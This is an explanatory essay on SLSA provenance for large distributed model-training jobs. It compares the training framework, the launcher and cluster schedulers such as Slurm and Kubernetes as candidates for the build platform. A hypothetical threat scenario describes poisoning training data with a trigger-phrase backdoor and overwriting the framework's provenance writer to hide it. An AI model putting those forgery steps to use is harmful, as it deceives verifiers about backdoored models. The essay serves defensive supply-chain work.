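# Which component counts as the build platform for a distributed training job

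## What a build platform is and what a training job is made of

In software supply-chain security, a build platform is all the machines, programs and people that someone has to trust in order to trust the record of how a piece of software was made. That record, called provenance, is a signed file that names the platform, lists the inputs it received and identifies the output. For ordinary software, the platform is usually easy to identify, because a company compiles its code on its own build servers or on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions, and the same infrastructure signs the record. It is harder to identify for the weights of a large machine-learning model, which come from a training job that runs for weeks on hundreds of processors, because half a dozen separate systems help start the job and keep it running.

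Which component counts as the build platform matters to the verifier, who checks the provenance before relying on the model and may be a release gate inside the company, a customer, an auditor or a regulator. A digital signature proves that the holder of a key approved an exact sequence of bytes. The value of that approval depends on what the key holder could know about the bytes and whether anyone else could have used the key. Google (2023) recommended that developers sign their models after training, because the signature lets users confirm that they have the file the trainer uploaded and detect any later swap. The signature does not protect users from a file that was already wrong at upload. OpenSSF (the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body) points out that nothing on public model hubs shows that an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training.

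Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) describes the same limit for releases of Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines. A signature on a Kubernetes image shows whether the image went through the official promotion process, but not how it was built or from which source. Provenance can fill that gap, though few people check it in practice. To check it, a user has to know who builds the image, which identity signs the provenance, which builder is named in the provenance, and which repository the source comes from. Three of those four items concern the builder and its signer.

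Examining a model is unlikely to make up for a weak record of its training. Google's 2023 post compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled program in search of malware, and Google (2025) goes further, describing models as an uninspectable collection of weights. If nobody can tell from the weights whether someone tampered with the training, the evidence has to come from the training record.

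The 2023 post is also the starting point for the approach taken here. In it, Google argued that a training process can count as a "build", since it turns input data into output data, and that training data can count as a dependency, like a library that a program needs in order to compile. Google concluded that the existing rules for builds apply to training without special extensions, though it wanted more work on how to describe datasets and pretrained models. Google's 2024 white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues) adopts this idea, defining an artifact as any serialized set of bits, including an AI model, and a build as whatever transforms input artifacts and parameters into output artifacts. The 2023 post recommended existing build services, such as Google Cloud Build and GitLab CI, only for models that train without GPUs or TPUs, the specialised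 processors on which all large models depend. It named no platform for jobs on a GPU cluster.

### The SLSA build model

The common standard for build records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that OpenSSF hosts. The latest version, 1.2, was announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). It added a separate track for source code and stayed compatible with version 1.1, so the older definitions of builds still apply.

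SLSA's *Build* terminology describes a build in four steps. A tenant, the user who wants something built, invokes the build and supplies external parameters, which are literal values such as a repository address and a branch name. The platform's control plane interprets those parameters, fetches an initial set of dependencies, sets up a build environment and starts execution there. The tenant's steps then run in that environment, perhaps fetching more dependencies, and write one or more output artifacts. Finally, from Build Level 2 upwards, the control plane produces provenance that describes the whole process.

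SLSA treats the tenant as untrusted, which means the record has to hold up even if the tenant lies or someone has stolen the tenant's password. The tenant controls what happens inside the build environment but, by definition, not the control plane. An admin manages the control plane and has privileged access that would allow them to tamper with it or with builds. The platform includes everything a verifier must trust for the build to run faithfully, and everything those things depend on, directly or indirectly (the specification calls this the "transitive closure"). This covers hardware, people and organisations as well as software.

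Under the definitions, the build environment of a distributed build is the collection of all the machines, containers or virtual machines that run steps. A training job on 64 machines is therefore one build in one environment, and an intruder on any of those machines is inside that environment.

The word "builder" is ambiguous. People use it for the build platform, the build environment, the user who started the build, and tools such as compilers, so SLSA recommends avoiding it except as the name of a field in the provenance. In Google's 2023 post, "builder" means the trainer who uploads the model. Two people can therefore agree that the builder must sign the model but have different signers in mind.

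### What the provenance contains

SLSA recommends the attestation format from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a supply chain. An in-toto attestation has an outer envelope, which holds the signature, and an inner statement, which ties a claim to particular files. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives the statement four fields. `_type` identifies the schema. `subject` lists the artifacts, each with a name and a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim, and `predicate` holds the claim.

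The predicate for build provenance has two parts. `buildDefinition` records the inputs to the build, which are the `buildType` (an identifier for the build template), `externalParameters`, `internalParameters` and `resolvedDependencies`. `runDetails` records the builder's `id`, an identifier for the run, its start and finish times, and any by-products such as logs.

SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted because they come from the tenant, so a verifier must compare them with what a good build should look like. Internal parameters are optional, and verifiers need not check them because they come from the platform, which verifiers already trust. A learning rate, for example, must be checked if the researcher sets it but not if the platform does. Where an organisation draws the boundary of the platform therefore determines how much of a training job verifiers have to check.

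In the record, this boundary is identified by `builder.id`, a web-style identifier for the whole platform, including its hardware and people. SLSA intends this identifier to be the sole basis for deciding which Build Level an artifact has reached. A platform that runs in several modes with different security must give each mode its own identifier. The identifier should lead to documentation that explains its scope and lists any fields that tenants fill in.

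### Build Levels 1 to 3

The Build Track has three levels above zero, and each sets requirements for provenance and for isolating the build from outside influence.

Level 1 requires the build process to generate provenance, a record that identifies the output by its digest and describes how the build proceeded. The producer must also build in a consistent way so that others know what to expect. The record may be unsigned and incomplete, and the build may run on a laptop. SLSA describes such a record as trivial to forge. It still helps catch mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code, and a training team would get that benefit from a script that writes this record beside each checkpoint.

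Level 2 requires the build to run on a hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance itself. A company's own GPU cluster can qualify as hosted, since the rule allows dedicated infrastructure and excludes only an individual's workstation. The platform must have some control that stops tenants from tampering with the provenance, but the specification sets no minimum strength for that control. The purpose is to deter employees from faking provenance, since they would have to mount a deliberate attack and risk being fired. Tenants may still supply the names and digests of the outputs and any field that Level 2 does not require, such as the list of dependencies.

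Level 3 requires the same fields but makes them much harder to fake. The control plane must generate or verify every field except the output names and digests, and the tenant's steps must not be able to access the signing key. The list of external parameters must be complete, so that outsiders have no other way to influence the build. Level 3 also requires stricter isolation, so builds that overlap in time must not be able to affect each other, even within one project. Each build must start in a fresh environment, no build may plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, and the platform may not open a service that allows remote influence unless the provenance captures what comes through it.

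The exception for output digests makes sense because the tenant's steps can write any file as the output. A researcher could submit a job that copies somebody else's weights into the output directory, and accurate Level 3 provenance would show that this job, with this script, produced those weights. A verifier would discover the copying only by reading the script or the parameters and finding no training in them.

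Even a perfect SLSA Level 3 record guarantees only that a well-intentioned build runs securely. A tenant can still write a risky build, such as one that hands work to a remote service outside the platform. The level covers a single build but not its dependencies, so it gives no assurance about how the training data was assembled or how a pretrained model that the job starts from was produced. SLSA also does not address an organisation that deliberately makes a malicious artifact, although it can reduce the risk from insiders in an organisation that the verifier otherwise trusts.

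### One training job, layer by layer

As a hypothetical example, a researcher at a company wants to pretrain a language model for 40 days on 64 nodes, which are servers with 8 GPUs each. The job uses 512 GPUs and about 490,000 GPU-hours. The code and configuration file are in a directory on a shared filesystem that every node can read. The final checkpoint, the saved state of the model at the end of training, takes up 1.28 TB.

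The researcher logs in to the cluster and submits a script with one command. The script requests 64 nodes, names a container image and contains the line that starts the training program. It is the first part of the launcher, which is whatever starts the training processes on the nodes. The script is the clearest record in the job of what the researcher wants, but the researcher can write anything in it.

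The command sends the request to the scheduler, the system that assigns nodes to jobs. On many research clusters this is Slurm; elsewhere it is Kubernetes with its job controllers. The scheduler checks that the account may use the machines, queues the job, and starts it on 64 nodes when they become free. It reliably records who submitted the job, when it started and stopped, and which nodes it ran on, and it keeps a copy of the submitted script or job description. It does not have the training code, because the script contains only a path to the program. The scheduler passes that path along without opening the file, so it does not check what the program does.

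Each node runs a node agent, a small program that takes the scheduler's instructions, starts processes on its own machine, enforces limits on them and reports back. The agent is `slurmd` under Slurm and the `kubelet` under Kubernetes. A draft for a future SLSA track defines something close to it, a "build agent", as a program that the platform supplies and that communicates with the control plane from inside a running build environment. A node agent usually runs beside the researcher's container on the same machine, so it is inside the build environment if the environment is the whole machine and outside it if the environment is only the container. This matters because the assessment guidance in SLSA version 1.1 requires platforms to isolate every build environment from the control plane, and the two come closest at the node agent.

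The node agent then starts a container through the node's container runtime. The container image is a packaged filesystem that here contains Python, the GPU libraries and the training framework. The runtime unpacks the image and attaches the shared filesystem, which holds the researcher's code. The image digest therefore identifies the libraries but not the researcher's code.

Inside each container, the second part of the launcher takes over. With PyTorch, a widely used framework, this is often `torchrun`. It starts 8 processes on its node, one for each GPU, assigns each process a number from 0 to 511, and gives them an address where they can find one another. It can restart the processes if one crashes. Its only inputs are the command line it received and the number of processes.

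The training framework reads the configuration, loads batches of data, computes how the weights should change, exchanges the results among all 512 GPUs and updates the model. The processes periodically save a 1.28 TB checkpoint, each writing its own share, which is 2.5 GB if the checkpoint is split evenly. The framework has more detailed information about the run than any other component, including the hyperparameters, the data files and the number of completed steps. But it runs in the same processes as the researcher's code, with the same permissions, so the researcher can change what it reports.

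The checkpoint store, which may be the shared filesystem or a separate object store, receives the files. It records each file's name, size and arrival time, and the account that wrote it. Nothing in the store distinguishes a file produced by a 40-day run from one that someone copied in by hand.

Some organisations add a pipeline controller that submits the job for the researcher. Organisations that rent their nodes also depend on a cloud provider's control plane, which creates the machines before any scheduler can use them.

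### Why no single component is the platform

An attempt to fill in the provenance for this job shows how widely its contents lie scattered.

| Provenance field | Value for the example job | Where the information lies |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Names and digests of the checkpoint files | The store holds the bytes; some program still has to compute the digests |
| `externalParameters` | Script, image name, node count, configuration | The scheduler, except for the configuration, which is on the shared filesystem |
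| `resolvedDependencies` | Digests of the image, the code and the datasets | Node agents for the image; the filesystem and the framework for the rest |
| Run identifier and times | Job number, start, finish | The scheduler |
| `builder.id` | An identifier for the platform | No component; the organisation has to choose it |

The last row follows from the definition. If the platform is everything a verifier must trust, no single program can be the platform, however central it is to the job. In SLSA's example, a particular instance of Tekton, an open-source system for running build pipelines, could be a build platform, but Tekton itself is not. Similarly, a Slurm cluster that a named team administers on named hardware might be a platform, but the Slurm software can't be, because a verifier who trusts the software still doesn't know who has the administrator's password.

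The original question therefore splits into three, each with its own answer. One is which component acts as the control plane. The definition requires the control plane to start each build, produce the provenance and lie beyond the tenant's control, and no component in the example job does all three. `torchrun` starts the training processes, but it runs inside the researcher's own environment. The scheduler starts the job and is outside the researcher's control, but it keeps an accounting record, which falls well short of signed provenance.

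Another question is who is inside the boundary. SLSA leaves the level of detail to judgement. GitHub's own build machines can share one identity, because outsiders see them all as GitHub, but machines that customers supply may each need their own, because not every verifier trusts every customer. The requirements apply to every system that helps determine what the provenance contains. If the platform alone generates the record and only uses a machine to run steps, the machine is exempt. If the machine generates the record, it must meet all the requirements, and if both contribute, both must comply. Suppose the example job's provenance took its times from the scheduler and its dataset list from the training framework. That could pass at Level 2 if the dataset list were documented as a field the tenant fills in. At Level 3 the control plane would have to check the list, and the framework could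 not do this check while it shares its processes with the researcher's code.

The remaining question is who holds the signing key. The provenance format treats the signer and the builder as separate, so one signer can sign for several platforms, and verifiers must accept only specific signer-builder pairs. For example, GitHub may sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build. The company in the example could run a small signing service outside the cluster that reads the job's details from the scheduler, then generates and signs the provenance. The scheduler and the signing service would then together make up the control plane, and `builder.id` would have to represent both of them, the nodes, and the people who administer all of it.

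## The training framework or launcher as the builder

A signing service that reads job details from the scheduler can record only the information the scheduler has, which in the example job is a script with a path in it. Most of what a verifier wants to know about the training arises later, inside the 512 training processes. This is the best reason for letting the training framework, or the launcher that starts it, act as the builder and write the provenance.

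### What only the framework can record

Hyperparameters are the settings that govern how a model learns. The researcher's configuration file may set a learning rate, but a command-line option can override the file, the framework fills in defaults for anything the file omits, and a schedule usually changes the rate during training. The framework combines all of these, so it has the actual values used at each step, while other components have at most some of the inputs.

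The order of the training data is even harder to reconstruct from outside. In one common scheme, all 512 processes shuffle the list of examples with the same random seed, so they all get the same order. Process r then takes the items at positions r, r + 512, r + 1,024 and so on. Which GPU trained on which example therefore depends on the dataset, the seed and the number of processes, called the world size. If a node failed on day 12 and the launcher restarted the job on the other 63, the world size would fall to 504. Each process would then take every 504th item, and each training step would cover fewer examples unless someone raised the batch size per GPU. The scheduler would record the loss of the node, but not the step or checkpoint from which training resumed.

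The framework also handles each checkpoint before any other component does. Each process has its 2.5 GB share in memory and can compute a digest as it writes the file. A program that runs later has to read 1.28 TB back from storage and assume that nobody has changed it since it was written.

A framework's record also looks the same on Slurm, Kubernetes and rented machines, so a team that moves between clusters needs only one format. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) designed *Atlas*, a provenance system from Intel Labs, to collect records close to where a model changes, because they expect this to produce more faithful metadata than a description written afterwards. They also warn that traditional job schedulers often lack the monitoring that fine-grained records need. Their prototype adapts to different frameworks through PyTorch's hooks and Keras's callbacks, which are functions the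 framework calls at set points during training.

Many teams already keep a record of this kind in an experiment tracker, a service that receives the training script's settings and results. In the Weights & Biases tracker, a run holds a configuration, a summary and anything else the script logs. A run in MLflow, an open-source tracker that Databricks offers as a hosted service, holds parameters, metrics and tags. For each dataset, it can also hold a source, a schema and summary statistics such as the number of rows. This is much more than a scheduler records. However, Databricks warns that the listed source may not reproduce the dataset exactly if someone modified the data before use.

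*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues at Ghent University, 2026) describes a training service that signs a list of each model's ingredients. As future work, it suggests developing "safe trainers", a name that plays on safetensors, a file format for weights that cannot carry executable code. Framework developers would change popular frameworks to produce verifiable evidence of the training process, for example through a standard interface that external tools could use to monitor a run. The team expects that this would make it possible to prove that someone trained a model as claimed. They have not built a safe trainer yet, and they say it would take close collaboration between framework developers, researchers and industry.

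SLSA's definitions do not rule out a training framework as the build platform, since they accept a special-purpose system for a single project, or even an individual's workstation. A team could declare its framework to be its platform and give it a `builder.id`. Whether a verifier should accept that identifier depends on who controls the framework while it runs.

### Why the record is the tenant's own claim

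The launcher and the framework run with the researcher's permissions, so the researcher can easily change what they report. Most training code is in Python, where a script can replace the framework's functions while the program runs. One line of code can replace the function that writes the provenance with one that writes whatever the researcher likes. This doesn't change the framework's files on disk or the image digest.

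Someone other than the researcher could also forge a record that the framework writes. An attacker with a stolen password can submit the same job, and any package that the training code imports runs with the same permissions. SLSA's guidance on assessing platforms assumes that even an ordinary project contributor can run arbitrary code inside the environments of their own builds, so a contributor could forge the record without breaking into the system.

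Experiment trackers have the same weakness. The Weights & Biases documentation explains how to edit the configuration, name, tags and notes of a finished run without repeating the experiment. Databricks' *Update*, an MLflow API reference page, lists a run's status, end time and name among the fields that a client can change. Users can have ordinary reasons for such edits. In the Weights & Biases forum thread *Can you edit config of a run after it finishes?*, aceticia wanted to fill in settings that an outdated script had ignored, called this very bad practice, and learned that it was possible. Spoczynski and colleagues write that trackers typically provide only unauthenticated metadata. Signing each entry would prove which account sent it, but the researcher controls that account and could still sign a false entry.

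Suppose a build with external parameters P would produce an artifact with digest X, and a build with different parameters P′ would produce one with digest Y. According to SLSA, a forger wants provenance that records Y as the output of a build with parameters P. The forger can either tamper with a legitimate build whose provenance will match expectations anyway, or run an illegitimate build and alter its provenance until it matches.

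In the example job, let P be the script, image and configuration that the company reviewed, including a list of approved datasets. P′ is identical except for one extra data file, whose examples teach the model to misbehave when it meets a certain phrase. X is the checkpoint that the reviewed job would have produced, and Y is the checkpoint with the hidden behaviour. If the framework writes the provenance, the forgery goes like this:

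1. The researcher, or someone using the researcher's account, submits the job with P′.
2. The framework trains on the approved data and the extra file.
3. The forger's code replaces the function that writes the record. The new function copies the reviewed configuration and lists only the approved datasets.
4. The process computes the true digest of the final checkpoint, Y, puts it in the record, and signs the record with any key or token that it can read.

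The verifier's checks then all succeed. The signature is valid, the digest matches the file, the `builder.id` is the expected one, and the parameters are the ones the company approved. X does not exist, so nobody can compare it with Y. Producing X would take another 490,000 GPU-hours, and even two untampered runs of this size may not give identical bytes.

SLSA's catalogue of threats describes nearly the same scenario for ordinary software. In its examples, an adversary controls the build worker (the machine that runs the build steps) and uses it either to put a false source repository in the provenance or to sign a false record directly. The remedy in both cases is for the control plane to generate and sign the provenance, while the worker reports only the output artifacts.

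Vandendriessche and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own service. They bar custom scripts because users who could run their own code during training could bypass the attestation, falsify the record or tamper with the files. Their argument also limits what a safe trainer could prove, because an external tool that queries the framework through a standard interface gets its answers from a process that the researcher controls. Such an interface would make honest training easier to document, and a forger would have to keep false answers consistent for 40 days. Stronger proof would require someone other than the researcher to determine which framework runs and protect it while it runs.

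The framework's record works on any cluster because it depends on nothing outside the job, but this means that nothing outside the job supports it. Treating the framework as the build platform also gives verifiers more platforms to assess. SLSA advises verifiers to trust a small number of hardened platforms and then check many artifacts automatically. If every research team's copy of a framework were a platform, a verifier would have to assess each copy, and reassess it whenever the team changed its code.

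### What SLSA lets a tenant supply

SLSA makes exceptions that let tenants supply the output names and digests and, at Build Level 2, any provenance field that is not required. The SLSA provenance format requires the build type, the external parameters and the builder's identifier.

| What the framework could report | Provenance field | May the tenant supply it at Level 2? | At Level 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
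| Names and digests of the final checkpoint files | `subject` | Yes | Yes |
| Settings that the researcher chose | `externalParameters` | No | No |
| Datasets and code that the job read | `resolvedDependencies` | Yes | Only if the control plane verifies them |
| Start and finish times | `metadata` | Yes | Only if the control plane verifies them |
| Logs and the final, combined configuration | `byproducts` | Yes | Only if the control plane verifies them |

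The Level 3 column involves some interpretation. At Level 3, tenants must not be able to inject or alter anything in the provenance "except as noted" in the Level 2 requirement, which contains both exceptions. But the specification describes its example of an optional field, the list of dependencies, as something a tenant may generate "at Build L2". The safer reading is that at Level 3 the tenant may supply only output names and digests.

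Hyperparameters that the researcher chose, such as the learning rate, are external parameters whichever program reports them. The framework should not put them in `internalParameters`, which verifiers need not check, even though that field is also optional and the Level 2 rule could be misread as allowing it.

The exception for digests still applies at Level 3 because a job can always copy a file to its output, so a false digest gains the forger nothing. In SLSA's example, a genuine package has the digest `abcdef` and comes from the repository `good/my-package`. A malicious build from `evil/my-package` falsely reports the same digest, and the verifier rejects its provenance because the source is wrong. In the earlier notation, the forger wanted provenance linking P to Y but obtained provenance linking P′ to X. SLSA notes that, technically, a forger who has only the digest could not copy the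 file, but says this causes no known problem.

This argument assumes that P determines what the build does. In the example job, the scheduler's copy of P contains a path to a program on the shared filesystem. The researcher could leave P unchanged, change the program at that path, train on the extra data and report Y honestly. A control plane that signed the scheduler's record would then link P to Y, even though no one had forged any field. The incomplete parameters would be at fault, not the digest rule, but letting the framework supply digests is still only as safe as the platform's record of the code.

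### Pinned images, signed launchers and sidecars

Supporters of a framework-based record can try to protect the framework from the researcher. In the talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, GitLab engineering director Mishaev gives a way to test any such measure, which is to ask whether an attacker who fully compromises a build job can still produce a trusted attestation.

The company could pin the framework image by having the job name its container image by digest and the node agent refuse any other. This fixes the versions of PyTorch, the GPU libraries and the code that writes the provenance. It prevents an accidental upgrade between restarts, which is a hazard over 40 days, and it stops an outsider who can replace an image in the registry but cannot submit jobs. It does not stop the researcher, whose code comes from the shared filesystem and loads into the same process as the pinned framework.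 The company could close that gap by also putting the reviewed training code in the image, removing the shared filesystem and fixing the start command, so that the researcher could supply only data and settings. The assurance would then come from whatever component enforces those restrictions, and the framework would be one of that component's parts.

A company's security team might instead sign an approved copy of the launcher, such as `torchrun` or the submit script, and have each node check the signature before running it. The check would detect changes to the shared copy and give the company confidence that all 64 nodes started their processes in the same way. But the signature covers only the launcher's bytes. An approved launcher will still start a malicious training script, because it starts whatever program the command line names. If the check runs inside the researcher's container,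 the researcher can also skip it.

A launcher that holds the key for signing provenance fails Mishaev's test. The launcher runs under the researcher's account, and other processes under that account can usually read its files and environment variables, and often its memory. Mishaev lists signing inside the job first among the obstacles that keep teams at Level 2, because a job that can execute arbitrary code can sign arbitrary outputs. Replacing the stored key with a short-lived credential would give a thief less time to use what they stole, but the researcher's code could still request a credential while the job runs.

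The most promising of these measures is a sidecar, a second container that runs beside the training container. In Atlas, a sidecar monitors the training pipeline, hashes its input and output files, and produces the signed records. If the sidecar has its own account and key, the researcher's code can't simply overwrite its records or sign with its key. The sidecar can also hash checkpoints as they are written to storage, so a later swap would be detectable.

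A sidecar alone cannot confirm events inside the training processes. It can observe that a process opened a data file, but it depends on the framework's hooks for the learning rate in force and the order of the examples, and the researcher's code can change what those hooks report. The sidecar would then sign a false statement even though nobody had stolen its key. If the researcher writes the job description, the researcher can also substitute another sidecar image or leave the sidecar out. If the platform adds the sidecar to every job and keeps the key, the sidecar belongs to the control plane even though it runs on the same node, and SLSA's assessors would ask how the platform separates trusted processes from untrusted ones on that machine. Spoczynski and colleagues run the pipeline inside trusted hardware instead of relying on container boundaries to separate them. Their case studies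 covered the fine-tuning of two existing models, and they plan to support distributed training in future work. A job on 64 nodes would need a sidecar on every node and some way to combine 64 partial records into one.

### What framework metadata is good for

If the company has a control plane that records the submitted parameters and signs the provenance from outside the job, the framework's record becomes useful, because nobody has to rely on it for the most important claims.

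The framework's most direct use is to supply the output digests, which SLSA permits at every level. Each process can hash its own share of the checkpoint as it writes, and the control plane can place the resulting list in `subject`. The framework can also produce what SLSA calls by-products, files that may help with debugging or incident response. SLSA's examples are the build logs and a digest of the fully evaluated configuration, which for a training job means the hyperparameters after all overrides and defaults. SLSA advises listing intermediate files that would be hard to reproduce, rather than every intermediate file. Intermediate checkpoints from a 40-day run would be hard to reproduce, and an investigator who suspected a problem on day 20 would want them.

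Comparing the framework's log with the platform's own records can expose mistakes and clumsy forgeries. If the log lists 512 processes but the scheduler allocated 8 nodes with 64 GPUs in total, one of the records is wrong. If the log describes a restart on day 12 but the scheduler recorded no failed node or stopped process that day, someone should find out why. A careful forger would avoid such contradictions, so finding none is weak evidence that the log is genuine.

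It also helps if the platform collects the log while the job runs and does not let the researcher edit it afterwards. The researcher could still write false entries, but would have to do so before knowing what an auditor might ask. With a tracker that allows later edits, the researcher can change the entries after hearing the auditor's questions.

Verifiers should still ignore the framework's metadata when deciding whether to accept a model. SLSA lets platforms add extension fields to the provenance, and a platform could put seeds and world size there. But it advises that ignoring an extension field should never turn a rejection into an acceptance, so verifiers should not use such a field to reject an artifact that would otherwise pass. They could only use it to accept one that would otherwise fail, and they should never do that based on a field that the researcher's code fills in. The seeds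 and world size are there for people who want to repeat or investigate the run.

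## The cluster scheduler as the builder

Unlike the training framework, the scheduler runs under accounts that don't belong to the researcher. In Slurm, the controller (`slurmctld`) runs on a separate head node under a service account, and the node agent on each machine normally runs as root. Even by rewriting all the training code, the researcher in the example job could not change the controller's record of when the job started.

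No published author appears to argue outright that the scheduler is the build platform for a training job. The argument for this view has to rest on SLSA's definitions, which describe much of what a scheduler does.

### How well a scheduler fits the definition

SLSA's *Verifying build platforms*, a guide from an earlier edition of the specification, makes the control plane responsible for setting up each build, cleaning up afterwards and, from Build Level 2, generating and signing provenance. A scheduler already does the first two. For the example job, Slurm's controller accepts the request, allocates 64 nodes and starts the researcher's script on the first of them. The *Prolog and Epilog Guide* from SchedMD, Slurm's developer, describes how administrators can add a "prolog" script that prepares each node as root before the job's first step there, and an "epilog" script that cleans up every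 node when the job ends. If the epilog fails on a node, Slurm stops giving that node new work.

Kubernetes fits one part of the definition better than Slurm does. Under SLSA, the control plane should fetch an initial set of dependencies, and the Kubernetes node agent does this when it pulls the container image. Slurm moves no user files except the batch script, according to SchedMD's manual page for the submission command, *sbatch(1)*, so the image, code and data must already be somewhere the nodes can read.

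A team that named its scheduler as the build platform today would be choosing the right kind of component, but a verifier would have no provenance to check.

Choosing the scheduler also brings its administrators inside the boundary. SLSA's guide assumes that platform administrators can run code anywhere on the platform, read the control plane's secrets and log in to build environments. Slurm administrators can usually do all of this. Build Level 3 also requires a fresh environment for each build, but a Slurm node is usually a long-lived machine that runs many jobs in turn. Whether a job starts clean depends on how thoroughly the site's epilog script cleans up after the previous one.

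### What Slurm records

When the researcher submits the script, the controller must first verify who sent it. By default, Slurm does this with MUNGE, an authentication service that issues short-lived credentials containing the sender's user ID. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* tells administrators to install the same secret key on the controller, the database server, the nodes and the machines from which people submit jobs. Slurm's own alternative, available since version 23.11, also uses a shared key.

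The same key both creates and checks credentials, so anyone who becomes root on one of the 64 nodes could read it and submit a job in the researcher's name. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication*, which covers another way to log in to the controller, warns that being able to create tokens amounts to having root on the cluster. The platform's admins, in SLSA's sense, therefore include everyone who can read the key on any machine. The key is also unsuitable for signing provenance, because a customer given the key to check signatures could forge them too.

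After authentication, the controller can pass the request through a submit plugin. The samples in SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* include one that logs submission parameters and one that calls a Lua script. According to the plugin documentation in Slurm's source code, a site can use a submit plugin to log or modify the parameters. The job that Slurm accepts may therefore differ from the one the researcher submitted. A good record would keep the researcher's values as external parameters and the site's changes as internal ones.

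Slurm can also filter a request earlier, inside the submission command. SchedMD's *cli_filter Plugin API* describes hooks that run before the command contacts the controller. These hooks run in the researcher's own process, and the researcher could probably avoid them by sending the request another way, so provenance should draw on the controller's copy of the request.

The controller sends a record of each job to an accounting database, if the site has set one up. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that reads the database, lists 120 fields for version 25.11. They include:

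- the user, the full submission command and the working directory
- the nodes and the submission, start and end times
- the exit code, the number of restarts and any node whose failure killed the job

Slurm saves a job's batch script in its database only if the site turns this feature on. Edmon (2019), in *Store Job Scripts in Slurm Database*, asked SchedMD to save scripts automatically, and the company added this in version 21.08. Since version 22.05, Slurm has stored scripts by hash, so thousands of jobs with the same script share one copy (SchedMD, *Size limit when using AccountingStoreFlags=job_script*). A database administrator could still replace a script and its hash together, because nobody signs either one.

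Storage can also be temporary. Nielsen (2026) points out in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* that Slurm 26.05 added settings that delete old scripts and environments from its database. He suggests starting at 2,000 days and lowering the limit gradually. Some models may stay in use after the scripts that trained them are deleted.

The "environment" here is the set of variables the researcher had when submitting the job. The variable `PYTHONPATH`, for example, tells Python where to look for code. By changing it, the researcher could make an unchanged script import a different version of the training library. Level 3 requires a complete list of external parameters, so these variables belong in the provenance. Slurm saves them only if the site enables another option, and Edmon warned on SchedMD's user mailing list (2024) that this option had nearly filled his site's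 database server.

Some details of the database could mislead anyone who turned it into provenance:

- **Job numbers can repeat.** If an administrator resets the counter, two jobs can have the same number. The run identifier should also include the cluster's name and the record's unique database index.
- **Requeuing resets the submission time.** The original time remains in a duplicate record, which `sacct` hides by default.
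- **Some fields are editable afterwards.** These include the comment and the "derived" exit code, which is the highest code that any step returned. The manual mentions no such editing for the job's own exit code, so provenance should use that one.
- **Slurm doesn't count GPUs by default.** SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the configuration manual, lists CPUs, memory and nodes among the default resources. Administrators have to add GPUs, after which Slurm also tracks their memory and utilisation.

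### What Kubernetes records

The Kubernetes scheduler only chooses a node for each pod, a group of containers that run together. The API server, a set of controllers and the node agents share the work that Slurm's controller does.

A researcher sends the API server a structured description of the job, called an object. The server authenticates the sender, checks their permissions and passes the object through admission control, where plugins can modify the object and then accept or reject it. The server then stores the accepted object. Because the object has separate fields for the image, the command and the storage volumes, administrators can write rules about each. Under Slurm, much of the same information is in a shell script, which is harder to check automatically.

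The stored object does not identify the person who created it. It has a creation time, a unique ID and the names of the programs that set its fields, but those programs supply their own names. The API server records the researcher's authenticated name in its audit log, which administrators must switch on and can set to different levels of detail. The "Metadata" level records who sent a request, when, and which object it concerned. The "Request" level adds the text of the request before admission control changed it. "RequestResponse" also adds the object that the server returned, so it is the only level that captures both what the researcher asked for and what the cluster accepted.

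A job on 64 nodes needs 64 pods, which training controllers usually create for the researcher. Kubeflow Trainer, an open-source project for training models on Kubernetes, defines an object called a TrainJob. The TrainJob names a runtime, a template that the platform team often maintains, and adds the researcher's choices of image, command and number of nodes. Trainer's controller combines them into a JobSet, an object that manages related jobs as a group. The JobSet controller creates an ordinary Kubernetes Job, whose controller creates the pods. The 64-node job could therefore become one TrainJob, one JobSet, one Job and 64 pods. Many clusters also use Kueue, a queueing system that keeps the job suspended until the team's quota has room.

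The audit log shows the researcher's name only beside the request that created the TrainJob. The Job controller created the pods, so the log shows the controller's account beside them. Whoever writes the provenance has to follow the links from each pod back to the TrainJob to identify the researcher.

The TrainJob refers to its template only by name. The template's contents are internal parameters if only the platform team can edit them. If the researcher can edit them too, they are external parameters, and the provenance must include them in full.

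Container images raise a similar problem. The researcher may request an image by a tag such as `trainer:latest`, which someone can later point at another image. Each node agent reports, in the pod's status, the digest of the image it ran. If someone moved the tag on day 10 and a replacement node joined on day 12, that node could run different code from the other 63. The statuses would show the difference, but only until the pods are deleted. By default, Kubernetes deletes the JobSet, the Job and the pods when someone deletes the TrainJob.

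Some clusters run both Slurm and Kubernetes. SchedMD's *Slurm BoF SC25* (2025) describes Slurm Operator, which deploys Slurm inside Kubernetes, and Slurm Bridge, which applies Slurm's scheduling to Kubernetes workloads. On such a cluster, `builder.id` would have to represent both systems and both groups of administrators.

### What each could record about the example job

| Fact about the job | Slurm | Kubernetes |
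|---|---|---|
| Who submitted it | Yes | Only in the audit log |
| Script or job description | The script, if the site stores it | The object, until someone deletes it |
| Container image | A path or a name | A name, plus a digest from each node |
| Training code and configuration on the shared filesystem | Path only | Path only |
| Nodes and times | Yes | Yes, for each pod |
| Exit status | Yes | Yes, for each container |
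| Digest of the final checkpoint | No | No |

Slurm records the image differently depending on how the cluster starts containers. The accounting record has a container field, which holds the path to an unpacked image. Many GPU clusters use a plugin called Pyxis instead, and the image name then appears only in the submission command or the script. Slurm itself does not record a digest in either case.

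The most serious gap is the training code, since both systems record only its path. The researcher could edit the file between submission and start, or during the 40 days if the job restarts, and the scheduler's record would stay the same. SLSA's guide suggests asking which external parameters the control plane processes and which the build environment processes. Here, the scheduler processes the node count and the account, while the shell and the framework inside the environment process almost everything that affects the model.

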